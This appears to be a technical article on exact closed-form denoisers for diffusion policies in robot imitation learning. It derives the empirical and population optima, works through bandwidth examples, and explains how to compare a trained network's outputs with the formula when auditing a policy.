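# Exact denoisers as a baseline for auditing diffusion policies

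## Diffusion policies and the idea of an exact baseline

In robotics, a policy is any rule that turns observations into actions. A diffusion policy is a program that chooses actions for a robot or other agent by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps until an action remains. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the noise-removal procedure from image generators to produce robot motions, and reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 manipulation tasks. The method quickly became a standard approach, according to *Flowing With Purpose* (2026). The later robot model π0 and its successors follow the same general procedure but train the network with a variant called flow matching.

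A neural network removes the noise. It learns to do this by minimizing a squared error, and in some cases one can write down the exact function that minimizes this error, without using a network. That function can serve as a baseline. When it and the trained network are given the same input, the difference between their outputs is the network's departure from the best output under its training objective.

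### Copying a demonstrator

Most diffusion policies learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from recorded demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions, and the policy learns to map the readings to the actions.

In the Push-T task, for example, a robot has to push a T-shaped block across a flat surface onto a fixed T-shaped target, using a round fingertip. Chi and colleagues used 200 human demonstrations for the simulated version. The observation consists of the fingertip's position and either a camera image or the coordinates of nine keypoints on the block. An action is the two coordinates of the point the fingertip should move to next.

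The task is harder to clone than it looks, partly because errors compound. If the policy pushes slightly off line, the block moves into a position that no demonstrator produced, and the policy's next action is likely to be worse. Mishra and Manchester (2026), in *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, attribute these failures to differences between the observations in the demonstrations and those the robot encounters.

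The other difficulty is that a situation can have several good actions. To reach the far side of the block, the fingertip can go left or right, and the demonstrations contain both. A network trained with squared error to predict a single action learns the average of the two, which sends the fingertip straight into the block. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) identifies this as the weakness of simple regression outputs in robot models, which tend towards the mean of several action distributions even though the robot may not be able to execute that mean. A diffusion policy instead samples from the distribution of actions, so one run can go left and another right.

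The policy also outputs several actions at once. In Push-T, it takes the two latest observations and produces an action chunk, a sequence of 16 future fingertip positions (32 numbers). The robot carries out the first eight, then the policy generates a new chunk from new observations. Planning several steps together keeps the robot from going left on one step and right on the next, but executing too many steps before observing again makes it slow to react. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps worked best for most of their tasks. The same chunk size is still used in *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of visual representations for robots, whose policy denoises 16 steps at once.

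This alternation of looking and acting is closed-loop execution. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write that actions in this loop change both the environment and the observations available for later decisions. The loop lets a policy recover from disturbances. When the experimenters moved the block by hand while a real robot was making fine adjustments, the policy of Chi and colleagues re-planned at once and pushed from the opposite side. However, small differences between two policies can also grow over an episode, so a comparison of whole runs mixes each policy's choices with the consequences of its earlier ones.

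### One training step and one generated action

A single training step for Push-T goes as follows. The computer picks a moment from one of the demonstrations and reads off the observation $o$ and the chunk $A$ that the demonstrator went on to execute. It picks a noise level $\sigma$ at random, draws a list $z$ of 32 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and forms the noisy chunk $a = A + \sigma z$. The network receives the noisy chunk, the observation and the noise level, and predicts the noise $z$. The error is the squared distance between prediction and truth, and the computer adjusts the network's weights a little to reduce it. Averaged over demonstrations, noise levels and noise, the quantity that training reduces is the denoising loss:

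$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \varepsilon_\theta(A + \sigma z,\ o,\ \sigma)\rVert^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network and $\theta$ its weights. Predicting the noise and predicting the clean chunk are the same task, because subtracting the noise from the noisy chunk leaves the clean one. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, use the second form:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_\theta(A + \sigma z,\ o,\ \sigma) - A\rVert^2, \qquad D_\theta(a, o, \sigma) = a - \sigma\,\varepsilon_\theta(a, o, \sigma).$$

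At each noise level, the two errors differ only by a factor of $\sigma^2$, so a sufficiently flexible network has the same optimum under both losses. But the losses weight the noise levels differently, so a network of limited capacity may learn a different function from each.

To generate an action, the policy runs this in reverse. It starts from a chunk of pure Gaussian noise with no demonstration behind it. The network predicts the noise in the chunk, the program subtracts a fraction of the prediction, adds a small amount of fresh noise, and moves to the next lower noise level. In the notation of Chi and colleagues, with $k$ counting down to zero, one round is

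$$a^{k-1} = \alpha\left(a^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(o, a^k, k) + \text{fresh noise}\right),$$

where $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the size of the fresh noise follow a fixed schedule. Push-T in simulation takes 100 rounds per chunk. An episode of the maximum length, 300 steps, needs about 38 chunks and so roughly 3,800 calls of the network. On the real robot a faster sampler brought the count down to 16 rounds per chunk.

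The rounds at high noise settle the route, and the later ones remove collisions and smooth the path. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a noisy plan through a two-dimensional maze, which regions of the maze the finished path would cross. The classifier was right 95% of the time once the noise had fallen to $\sigma = 0.878$, and it improved little after that. An error in the network at high noise could therefore send the robot round the wrong side of an obstacle, while an error of the same size at low noise might only make it jitter.

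### The denoiser, the score and Tweedie's formula

The function $D$ in the second form of the loss is the denoiser. It takes a noisy action, an observation and a noise level, and predicts the clean action. The best possible denoiser is the average of all the clean actions that could lie behind the noisy one, each weighted by its probability given what the policy has in front of it:

$$D^*(a, o, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}[A \mid A + \sigma z = a,\ o].$$

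Statisticians call this a conditional mean. It minimizes expected squared error. For any guess $g$ at a random quantity with mean $m$, that error equals $\lVert g - m\rVert^2$ plus the quantity's variance, which does not depend on $g$, so the best guess is $m$.

The score is a second way to describe the same object. Adding Gaussian noise to the actions that are possible under observation $o$ gives a smooth density $p_\sigma(a \mid o)$ over noisy actions, and the score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla_a \log p_\sigma(a \mid o)$. It is an arrow attached to every noisy action, pointing in the direction in which the density rises fastest in relative terms. Tweedie's formula, which Beyler and Bach (2025), in *Optimal Denoising in Score-Based Generative Models*, trace through papers of 1956, 1961 and 2011, connects the two:

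$$D^*(a) = a + \sigma^2 \cdot \text{score}(a).$$

The best estimate of the clean action, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid a]$, is the noisy action $a$ plus $\sigma^2$ times the score, which is the gradient of the log of the noisy density. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) outlines the proof. The noisy density is an average of Gaussians, one centred on each possible clean action $x$. The gradient of each Gaussian at $a$ is its height there times $(x - a)/\sigma^2$. Averaging these gradients over $x$ and dividing by the noisy density gives the score. This turns the heights into the probabilities of each $x$ given $a$, so the score equals $(\mathbb{E}[x \mid a] - a)/\sigma^2$, and rearranging gives the formula.

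Plain regression drives into the block because it averages left and right. A denoiser also outputs an average, but generation can still settle on one side, as a toy case shows. Suppose that an action is one number, and that in some situation the expert chooses $-1$ (left) or $+1$ (right) with equal probability. Working through the weights gives $D^*(a) = \tanh(a/\sigma^2)$. With a lot of noise, $\sigma = 2$, the noisy action $a = 0.5$ is nearly uninformative, and the denoiser returns 0.12, close to the useless middle. With little noise, $\sigma = 0.5$, the same noisy action almost certainly came from the right, and the denoiser returns 0.96. Generation takes only a partial step towards the average in each round, and the average moves to one side as the noise falls. The random start and the noise added along the way determine which side.

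Implementations differ in what the network outputs, but the exact function can be converted to match each of them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows that the optimal noise prediction is $-\sigma$ times the score. A flow-matching network takes a mixture $x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$ of data $x_1$ and noise $x_0$, and predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. Its implied clean action is $x_t$ plus $(1-t)$ times the velocity, and *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026) uses Tweedie's formula to convert the velocity into a score. The original diffusion policy shrinks the action as it adds noise, so that the total variance stays constant. Wei and colleagues prove that dividing the noisy action by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ converts the simple additive version into this variance-preserving one, and that the optimal denoisers then return the same clean action.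 In a comparison between a trained policy and the formula, a scaling mistake in these conversions would look like a defect in the network.

### Why an auditor would want a reference

For most learned policies, nobody can say what the right output is for a given input. An auditor (anyone who checks a policy's behaviour before or during use) can count successes. On the real Push-T task, for example, the policy of Chi and colleagues succeeded in 95% of 20 episodes, compared with 20% for the better of two earlier methods. Success rates are useful, but an auditor cannot use them to judge whether the chunk generated for a particular camera image was reasonable, and rare behaviour may not appear in 20 episodes.

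The training loss is a poor guide too, because it does not fall to zero even for a perfect denoiser. Many clean actions can lie behind one noisy action, and no function can tell them apart. If $D^*$ is the exact denoiser for the distribution over which the loss takes its average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_\theta - A\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_\theta - D^*\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D^* - A\rVert^2.$$

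The last term is a floor that depends only on the data and the noise level. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it is the floor and how much is the network's error. An auditor who has $D^*$ can compute the residual, $D_\theta - D^*$, separately for every observation, noisy action and noise level, and see where it is large and in which direction it points.

Computing $D^*$ requires knowing the distribution of clean actions, which is unknown for a real human expert. However, a finite set of recorded demonstrations is itself a distribution that one can write down completely. Mishra and Manchester build working policies from its exact score, which reduces to a weighted average of stored actions. They suggest using such policies as a "diagnostic and mechanistic surrogate" for trained ones. An expert who follows a known rule also has an exact denoiser, and Chi and colleagues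 derived one for a simple linear controller as a sanity check on their method. The algebra does not settle whether a large residual is related to unwanted behaviour.

A denoiser can be "right" in several senses. It can be optimal for the data, meaning that it minimizes the training loss on the demonstrations collected (the empirical optimum). It can be optimal for the expert, meaning that it matches the distribution the demonstrations came from, as if there were unlimited numbers of them (the population optimum). Or it can lead to the behavior the designer wanted, which is not part of the loss. Wei and colleagues ran an experiment in which the demonstrations deliberately conflicted with the designer's goal. A robot was supposed to sort red and blue blocks into two bins, and the researchers trained one policy only on 200 demonstrations that used the wrong bins. It placed 83% of the blocks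 in a bin, and 3% of the blocks it placed were in the correct one.

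## The exact denoiser for a finite set of demonstrations

The empirical optimum is the easiest of these to compute because it depends only on the recorded demonstrations and the noise level. We start with the simplest case, which has no observations, only $N$ stored action chunks $A_1, \dots, A_N$.

### A weighted average of stored actions

Each training step picks one of the stored chunks with probability $1/N$. As a probability distribution, the list is therefore a set of $N$ point masses, spikes of zero width that each hold $1/N$ of the probability. Adding Gaussian noise spreads every spike into a bell, so the density of noisy actions is an average of $N$ bells:

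$$p_\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{N}(a;\ A_i,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

Given a noisy action $a$, any of the stored chunks could lie behind it, but the nearby ones are more likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $a$ came from $A_i$ is the height of the $i$-th bell at $a$ divided by the summed heights of all the bells. The factor $1/N$ and the bells' normalizing constants are the same for every chunk, so they cancel:

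$$w_i(a,\sigma) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert a - A_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert a - A_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

This operation (exponentiate a list of numbers, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one) is the softmax. The exact denoiser is the mean of the stored chunks under these weights,

$$D^*(a,\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i(a,\sigma)\,A_i,$$

and Tweedie's formula turns it into the score, $(D^*(a,\sigma) - a)/\sigma^2$.

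*Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics* (2026) credits the result to Karras and colleagues (2022) and Yi and colleagues (2023). *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* (Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) proves that the optimum does not depend on how training weights the noise levels, as long as every weight is positive.

As in the left-or-right example, the output moves from roughly the average of all the stored chunks at high noise to the nearest chunk at low noise. The noise level at which this happens depends on the distances between chunks. Suppose a noisy action came from $A_1$, and $A_2$ lies at distance $r$ from $A_1$. Subtracting the two exponents shows that the logarithm of $w_1/w_2$ is $r^2/2\sigma^2$ on average. The distance $r$ tends to grow with the number of coordinates. If the two chunks differ by 0.2 in every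 coordinate and $\sigma = 0.5$, the average logarithm is 0.16 for a single two-dimensional action, 2.56 for a Push-T chunk of 32 numbers (odds of about 13 to 1), and 246 for a small colour image of 3,072 numbers.

For images, the weighted average nearly always reduces to a single training image. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images. Less than a fifth of the way from noise to data, the exact prediction already pointed in almost the same direction as the prediction for one training image alone. On two-dimensional toy data, this happened much later. Robot action chunks lie somewhere between these cases, so results about exact denoisers for images need checking before anyone applies them to policies.

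### Why the exact denoiser copies

If generation follows this denoiser all the way to zero noise, it ends at one of the stored chunks. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) gives a short argument for this. Generation with the exact score reverses the noising process, so if it starts from the noisy distribution, it reproduces the density $p_\sigma$ at every noise level on the way down. At $\sigma = 0$, that density is the original set of point masses, so only the stored chunks have any probability. The argument holds whether or not the sampler adds fresh noise in each round.

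The mechanism is easier to see along a single trajectory. Some samplers add no fresh noise and instead solve a differential equation from high $\sigma$ down to zero:

$$\frac{da}{d\sigma} = \frac{a - D^*(a,\sigma)}{\sigma}.$$

Once the noise is small compared with the distances between stored chunks, one chunk $A_n$ normally has nearly all the weight, and $D^*$ is close to the constant $A_n$. With a constant in its place, the equation has a simple solution for all $\sigma$ below some $\sigma_0$:

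$$a(\sigma) - A_n = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}\left(a(\sigma_0) - A_n\right).$$

Halving the noise halves the distance to the stored chunk, and both reach zero together. The approximation holds because the other weights shrink like $e^{-c/\sigma^2}$ for some positive constant $c$, far faster than the distance does. Baptista and colleagues prove that every trajectory ends either at a stored point or at a point equally close to two or more stored points.

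The exception occurs, for example, when the stored actions are $-1$ and $+1$ and a trajectory starts at exactly 0. The weights stay equal, so the trajectory stays at 0, the useless midpoint. Baptista and colleagues conjecture that a random start has probability zero of leading to such an exception, and their simulations are consistent with this. Their theorem and the argument about distributions together imply the same result, because if such starts had positive probability, the final distribution would have some probability away from the stored points, and it has none. The result also holds for real samplers, which start from pure Gaussian noise instead of the exact noisy distribution, because both densities are positive everywhere and therefore have the same sets of probability zero.

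Practical samplers stop at a small positive noise level. Li, Chen and Li (2024), in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model*, show that sampling with the exact empirical score then produces a training sample with a slight Gaussian blur. For a robot, that would be a recorded chunk with some jitter. They also show that, with enough data, the exact empirical score is close on average to the score of the underlying distribution, so closeness by that measure does not rule out copying.

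### Adding the observation

A policy also receives an observation, so the data now consist of windows $(o_i, A_i)$, each pairing what the robot observed at some moment with the chunk that followed. The training loss at one noise level is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(A_i + \sigma z,\ o_i,\ \sigma) - A_i\rVert^2.$$

If no two observations are identical, each term involves the denoiser at a different observation, so one can minimize the terms separately. The solution is $D^*(a, o_i, \sigma) = A_i$ for every noisy action $a$, which means that at a recorded observation the optimal denoiser always returns the chunk that the demonstrator executed there. If several windows share an observation, the softmax formula applies to those windows alone.

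The minimum training loss is therefore zero when the observations are unique, because each observation determines the clean action in the dataset. The minimum population loss is usually positive, because an expert in the same situation might have acted differently. A network whose loss on the recorded demonstrations keeps falling towards zero is approaching the empirical optimum and may be moving away from the population optimum.

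The loss has no term for observations outside the recorded ones, so any output there is equally good. Baptista and colleagues state formally that the conditional optimum is undefined at these observations, and that a trained model's behaviour there depends entirely on how smoothly its class of functions varies with the observation. This is a serious problem for a robot because keypoint coordinates almost never repeat exactly, and camera images do so even less often. Practically all the observations a running policy receives are therefore ones where the empirical optimum is undefined.

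To get a formula that covers them, somebody has to decide how far a demonstration's influence extends. Mishra and Manchester do this by keeping the point masses in the action but spreading each window's observation into a Gaussian bell of width $h$, the bandwidth:

$$p(a, o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta(a - A_i)\,K_h(o - o_i), \qquad K_h(u) \propto \exp\left(-\lVert u\rVert^2/2h^2\right).$$

Here $\delta$ stands for a point mass. Dividing by the total over all actions gives the distribution of actions at the observation $o$. It still consists of point masses on the stored chunks, but the masses now depend on how close each window is:

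$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_i q_i(o)\,\delta(a - A_i), \qquad q_i(o) = \frac{K_h(o - o_i)}{\sum_j K_h(o - o_j)}.$$

The next step adds noise to the action only, which turns the point masses into bells, $p_\sigma(a \mid o) = \sum_i q_i(o)\,\mathcal{N}(a; A_i, \sigma^2 I)$. The $q_i$ do not depend on $a$, so the steps that proved Tweedie's formula carry over and give the conditional score:

$$\nabla_a \log p_\sigma(a \mid o) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\sum_i w_i A_i - a\right), \qquad w_i = \text{softmax}_i\left(-\frac{\lVert a - A_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\lVert o - o_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

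The conditional denoiser is again $\sum_i w_i A_i$. A stored chunk counts for a lot if it is close to the noisy action and its observation is close to the current one. (Mishra and Manchester's working policy also averages over small random shifts of the noisy action, so that it can blend stored chunks. The derivation here leaves that out.)

*Behavioral Denoising* (Jia, Zhang and Manchester, 2026) interprets the bandwidth $h$ as the width of Gaussian noise added to the observation. When the action also receives Gaussian noise, of width $\sigma$, the weights are exactly the posterior probabilities of the windows. The formula is therefore the optimum for a network trained with noise of width $h$ added to the observations. For a network trained on the unmodified recorded observations, the formula is an assumption about what happens between them.

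Jia and colleagues also work out what happens at both ends of the noise scale. At very high noise, the denoiser becomes $\sum_i q_i(o) A_i$, an average of the stored action chunks weighted by how similar their observations are to $o$. Generating down to zero noise returns approximately one stored chunk, and the probability that it is chunk $i$ is roughly $q_i(o)$. The bandwidth therefore changes which chunks the policy copies and how often, but it does not stop the copying.

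### A worked example

Suppose there are two demonstrations, each with a one-number observation and a one-number action. The demonstrator chose $-1$ (left) at $o = 0$ and $+1$ (right) at $o = 1$. The robot is now at $o = 0.4$, the noisy action is $a = 0.2$, and $\sigma = 0.5$.

The noisy action is closer to the right-hand demonstration. Its squared distances are $1.2^2 = 1.44$ to the left action and $0.8^2 = 0.64$ to the right one. Dividing by $2\sigma^2 = 0.5$ gives penalties of 2.88 and 1.28. The observation is closer to the left-hand demonstration, with squared distances of 0.16 and 0.36. How much that counts depends on $h$. With $h = 0.3$, dividing by $2h^2 = 0.18$ adds 0.89 on the left and 2.00 on the right, for totals of 3.77 and 3.28. With $h = 0.1$ the additions are 8 and 18, for totals of 10.88 and 19.28. The softmax of the negative totals gives the weights:

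| Bandwidth $h$ | Weight of left ($-1$) | Weight of right ($+1$) | Denoiser's output | Chance that generation ends at left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.24 | about 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | −1.00 | above 99.99% |

The last column uses the observation weights $q_i$ alone. The data, the query and the noise level are the same in both rows, but the outputs differ by more than half the distance between the two actions. Here the formula simplifies to $D^* = \tanh(0.8 - 0.05/h^2)$, which changes sign at $h = 0.25$. Suppose a trained network returned $-0.5$ on this input. An auditor using $h = 0.3$ would find a residual of $-0.74$ and one using $h = 0.1$ would find $+0.50$, so they would disagree even about the direction of the error.

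The two demonstrations don't determine how the expert acts at other observations. The expert might switch from left to right at $o = 0.5$, choose between them at random with odds that depend on $o$, or vary the action smoothly, in which case the correct action at $o = 0.4$ would be $-0.2$. At zero noise, the closed-form policy cannot output $-0.2$, whatever the bandwidth.

The bandwidth also affects the formula's output at recorded observations. At $o = 0$, where the loss fixes the optimum at $-1$, the formula with $h = 0.3$ returns $-0.96$ for the same noisy action and noise level. The formula matches the empirical optimum exactly only in the limit as $h$ goes to zero, and in that limit the policy at any new observation copies the window with the nearest observation.

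### Choosing the bandwidth

Mishra and Manchester call the bandwidth $h$ the most important factor in their policy's performance, and they tuned it by hand for each task. Their values, scaled by the square root of the observation's dimension, range from 0.02 for a simple lifting task to 0.09 for Push-T. These values produce a working controller, but an auditor needs to know which $h$ describes the network. Success rates do not determine this, since performance on one of their assembly tasks stayed acceptable over orders of magnitude of $h$.

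*Memory-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Generalized Langevin Dynamics* (2026) uses the same kind of kernel to simulate physical systems with memory. It treats the bandwidth as a compromise, because a wider kernel averages more neighbours but mixes in data from unlike conditions. Those neighbours come from time series, so they hold less information than the same number of independent samples would. Robot demonstrations have the same problem. Two Push-T windows taken one step apart share 15 of their 16 actions, and a neighbourhood of 30 windows may come from one pass of one demonstration.

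The choice of distance matters as much as the choice of $h$. An observation may mix pixels, angles and gripper positions. Mishra and Manchester rescale it using the covariance of the nearest recorded observations, so that one unit is roughly one local standard deviation in every direction. They point out that raw distances between camera images are nearly useless, because in high dimensions all points become almost equally far apart. An auditor would first have to map the images to a small set of features. They also note that, with a suitable feature map, a Gaussian kernel can reproduce practically any continuous notion of similarity between observations. This makes the method flexible, but it also gives an auditor a lot of freedom in choosing what counts as "exact".

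It is safer to choose $h$ by how well the formula predicts held-out demonstrations, without looking at the network. Tuning $h$ until the formula agrees with the network makes the residual small by construction and could hide the difference that the audit was meant to find. It is also safer to report the residual over a range of bandwidths. If its size and direction stay the same across all plausible values, the residual is at least not an artefact of one choice of $h$.

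### Comparing a trained network with the formula

To compute the residual, $D_\theta - D^*$, the auditor first converts the network's output to a clean action. The common training schemes all form the noisy action as $a = gA + \sigma z$, where $g$ shrinks the clean action $A$ by a factor that depends on the noise level. Solving this equation for $A$ gives the conversion for each scheme.

| What the network predicts | Noisy action | Implied clean action |
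|---|---|---|
| Noise $\varepsilon$, no shrinking | $A + \sigma z$ | $a - \sigma\varepsilon$ |
| Noise $\varepsilon$, variance-preserving | $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,A + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z$ | $(a - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ |
| Velocity $v = z - A$ | $(1-s)A + sz$ | $a - sv$ |

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the fraction of the signal's variance that remains, and $s$ runs from 0 for data to 1 for noise. Some flow-matching code runs time in the opposite direction and flips the sign of the velocity. The formula needs the same shrinking factor $g$, so its weights compare $a$ with $gA_i$ instead of $A_i$. It then averages the unshrunk $A_i$.

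The choice of units affects which errors look large. A gap between two clean-action predictions becomes $1/\sigma^2$ times as large when expressed as a score. At $\sigma = 0.1$, this multiplies the squared error by 10,000, even though the robot would make the same movement. Expressing the gap as a velocity also magnifies it, but less. Bertrand and colleagues computed the squared error between trained and exact velocities at a series of times, for networks trained on 10 to 10,000 images. With larger training sets, the error peaked twice, once early in generation and once at the very end, where the exact velocity grows without bound. In clean-action units, the peak at the end would be much lower. An auditor should therefore report the mean squared residual in units of the action, separately for each noise level.

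The easiest inputs to produce for the comparison are noised training data, made by adding noise to the chunk in a recorded window. At these inputs, the mean squared residual equals the training loss minus its floor, an identity that *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) also derives for scores. When observations are unique, the floor is zero, so the formula adds no information beyond the training loss.

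Comparing a network with the exact denoiser on noised training data can be a very easy test. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, point out that Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the noised copies of a training image lie in a thin shell around it. For most noise levels the shells of different images do not overlap, and inside a shell the exact answer is the image at its centre. Song and colleagues compared image networks of four sizes with the exact score. The larger networks were closer to it on noised training images, but further from it on points that the networks visited while generating.

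An auditor can also add noise to held-out demonstrations, which neither the network nor the formula has used. Yi, Sun and Li (2023) did this with images in *On the Generalization of Diffusion Model*. They mixed test images with noise in about equal parts, then used each denoiser to remove the noise. The trained network nearly recovered the originals, but the exact formula could not, because it can only lead to training images. Both methods recovered the originals when they started from noised training images. So on held-out data, a large residual may mean that the network is right and the formula is wrong. The auditor should therefore also compare both with the action the demonstrator took.

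**Points visited during generation** matter most for what the robot does. The auditor runs the policy, records the observations it meets, and saves the noisy chunk after every denoising round. The auditor should then evaluate both functions at these same saved points. Yi and colleagues instead gave both denoisers the same 50,000 random starts and let each follow its own path for 50 steps. The paths grew further apart as generation went on, since each small disagreement changed all the later inputs. This comparison measures how far apart the outputs end up, but it does not show where the disagreement began.

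A hybrid run can show when the network's departures from the exact formula affect the outcome. Bertrand and colleagues generated images by following the exact velocity up to a switching time and the trained network afterwards. If they switched within the first fifth of the process, the results were as novel as the network's own. If they switched at two fifths or later, the final image was almost the same as the one from the exact formula alone, so the later disagreements, however large, hardly affected which image came out. The same experiment on a robot policy would show at which noise levels a residual can change the robot's route and at which it changes only the details of the motion.

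### What the formula costs

Evaluating the formula requires computing the distance from the noisy action to every stored chunk. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the computation for a batch is proportional to the product of the number of stored examples, the batch size and the dimension. They call this prohibitive at every training step on images. An audit needs far fewer evaluations, and robot actions have fewer dimensions than images. The distances between observations do not change during denoising, so the computer can calculate them once per chunk.

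Mishra and Manchester reduce the work further by using only the windows with the nearest observations, 2,000 of them for Push-T. With chunks of 12 two-dimensional actions, each denoising round needs 48,000 squared differences, and 100 rounds need 4.8 million. Their program took 0.083 seconds per chunk on a laptop processor, compared with 0.637 seconds for a trained network with the same number of rounds. Preparing the data took half a second, and training the network took 4 hours and 20 minutes.

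Leaving out distant windows is harmless if their weights are negligible, as they usually are with a small $h$. With a larger $h$, the cut-off acts as a second, hidden bandwidth, so an auditor should check that including more windows does not change the output. Drawing a random subset of windows is riskier. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a random subset gives the right answer on average if it always includes the example that produced the noisy input. A point visited during generation has no such example, so the auditor has to compute the full sum there. In every case the auditor needs the recorded demonstrations, which Mishra and Manchester see as a practical obstacle for large robot models trained on internet-scale data.

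## The exact denoiser when the expert's distribution is known

If the expert follows a known rule, an auditor can compute an exact denoiser without any demonstrations. The expert can be a scripted controller, but not a person steering a robot. This denoiser is the population optimum, and the auditor doesn't have to choose a bandwidth because the rule gives the distribution of actions at every observation.

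### A linear expert

Suppose the observation is a single number $x$, such as a cart's distance from a mark, and the expert pushes the cart back with a force proportional to that distance, $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is the gain. Chi and colleagues used this controller for their sanity check. The expert has only one action in state $x$, so the clean action behind any noisy action $a$ is $-Kx$, and the optimal noise prediction is $(a + Kx)/\sigma$. At a recorded state, the empirical and population optima agree because the recorded action is the only one the expert could have taken.

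The exact denoiser is less simple for action chunks because it has to account for variation in the later actions. Let the state change as $x_{t+1} = c\,x_t + b\,u_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is a random disturbance. On average, the expert's action $j$ steps later is $-K(c - bK)^j x_t$. Chi and colleagues conclude that a policy has to learn the dynamics implicitly to predict this action. The later actions also respond to the disturbances, so they vary even though the expert's rule is deterministic. One step ahead, the variance is $K^2$ times the variance of $w$.

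The spread may also come from the expert. Suppose the action is Gaussian with mean $-Kx$ and standard deviation $s$, written $u \sim \mathcal{N}(-Kx, s^2)$. The noise is independent of the action, so the variances add, and the noisy action has the distribution $\mathcal{N}(-Kx,\ s^2 + \sigma^2)$. Differentiating the log-density gives the score, and Tweedie's formula turns it into the denoiser:

$$\nabla_a \log p_\sigma(a \mid x) = -\frac{a + Kx}{s^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad D^*(a, x, \sigma) = \frac{s^2\,a + \sigma^2\,(-Kx)}{s^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

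The denoiser is a weighted average of the noisy action and the expert's mean action, $-Kx$. Its output is close to $-Kx$ when the noise is much larger than the expert's spread, and close to the noisy action when the noise is much smaller.

Take $K = 0.5$, $x = 2$, $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. The expert's mean action is $-1$, and the variances are $s^2 = 0.01$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.09$. For the noisy action $a = 0$, the score is $-1/0.1 = -10$, and the denoiser returns $0 + 0.09 \times (-10) = -0.9$. For $a = -1.5$, it returns $-1.05$.

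Now suppose that the dataset contains this state once, with the recorded action $-0.85$, an ordinary action for the expert at one and a half standard deviations from the mean. The empirical optimum then returns $-0.85$ for every noisy action. It differs from the population optimum by only 0.05 at $a = 0$ but by 0.20 at $a = -1.5$, so an auditor who compared the two functions at a single noisy action could easily underestimate the gap.

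The policies they generate also differ. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the population optimum gives the path

$$a(\sigma) + Kx = \text{constant} \times \sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2},$$

so a start that lies 1.5 standard deviations above the centre stays 1.5 standard deviations above it and ends at $-0.85$. Other starts end at other actions, and together they reproduce the expert's bell curve. With the empirical optimum, every start ends at $-0.85$.

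For actions with several coordinates, the variance $s^2$ becomes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the mean becomes a vector $\mu$. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, give the general form:

$$D^*(a, \sigma) = \mu + (\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,\Sigma\,(a - \mu).$$

Along each principal direction of $\Sigma$, with variance $\lambda$, the denoiser keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + \sigma^2)$ of the noisy action's distance from the mean. For an action chunk, it mostly keeps the deviations the expert often makes and mostly removes those the expert rarely makes.

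### Stability of the controlled system

An exact score also lets one work out how a policy and the machine it controls behave together. *Theoretical Closed-loop Stability Bounds for Dynamical System Coupled with Diffusion Policies* (Lauzier, Girard and Ferland, 2025) does this for a policy that saves time by taking only one denoising step before acting, so the machine keeps moving while the action is still partly denoised.

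In one dimension, the machine follows $dx/dt = r x + b u$, where a positive $r$ means that it drifts away if left alone. The action moves along the expert's score, $du/dt = -(u + Kx)/s^2$. For positive $r$, this pair of equations is stable if

$$bK > r \qquad \text{and} \qquad s < \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

The condition on $bK$ means that the expert's rule must stabilize the machine. The condition on $s$ limits how much the demonstrations may vary. When the expert's actions are widely spread, the score is weak and pulls the action towards $-Kx$ too slowly to stabilize the machine. With $r = 2$, $b = 1$ and $K = 3$, the limit on $s$ is 0.71. If denoising runs $\alpha$ times as fast as the machine, with diffusion coefficient $g$, the limit becomes $g\sqrt{\alpha/r}$, so faster denoising allows more spread.

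Lauzier and colleagues suggest judging datasets by this bound. They illustrate it with computed trajectories and do not train a network. They leave out the sampler's random noise and use the score of the clean actions at every stage. Substituting the noisy score derived above, at a fixed noise level, gives the stricter condition $s^2 + \sigma^2 < 1/r$.

### Trained networks on linear-Gaussian data

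*Dynamics-aware Diffusion Models for Planning and Control* (2025) trains networks on demonstrations from a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller of the form $u = -Kx$, acting on a four-dimensional system. The experiment measured how far the generated states and controls were from the regulator's in 100 test scenarios. This error combines the network's mistakes at all noise levels, so it does not show at which levels the denoiser went wrong.

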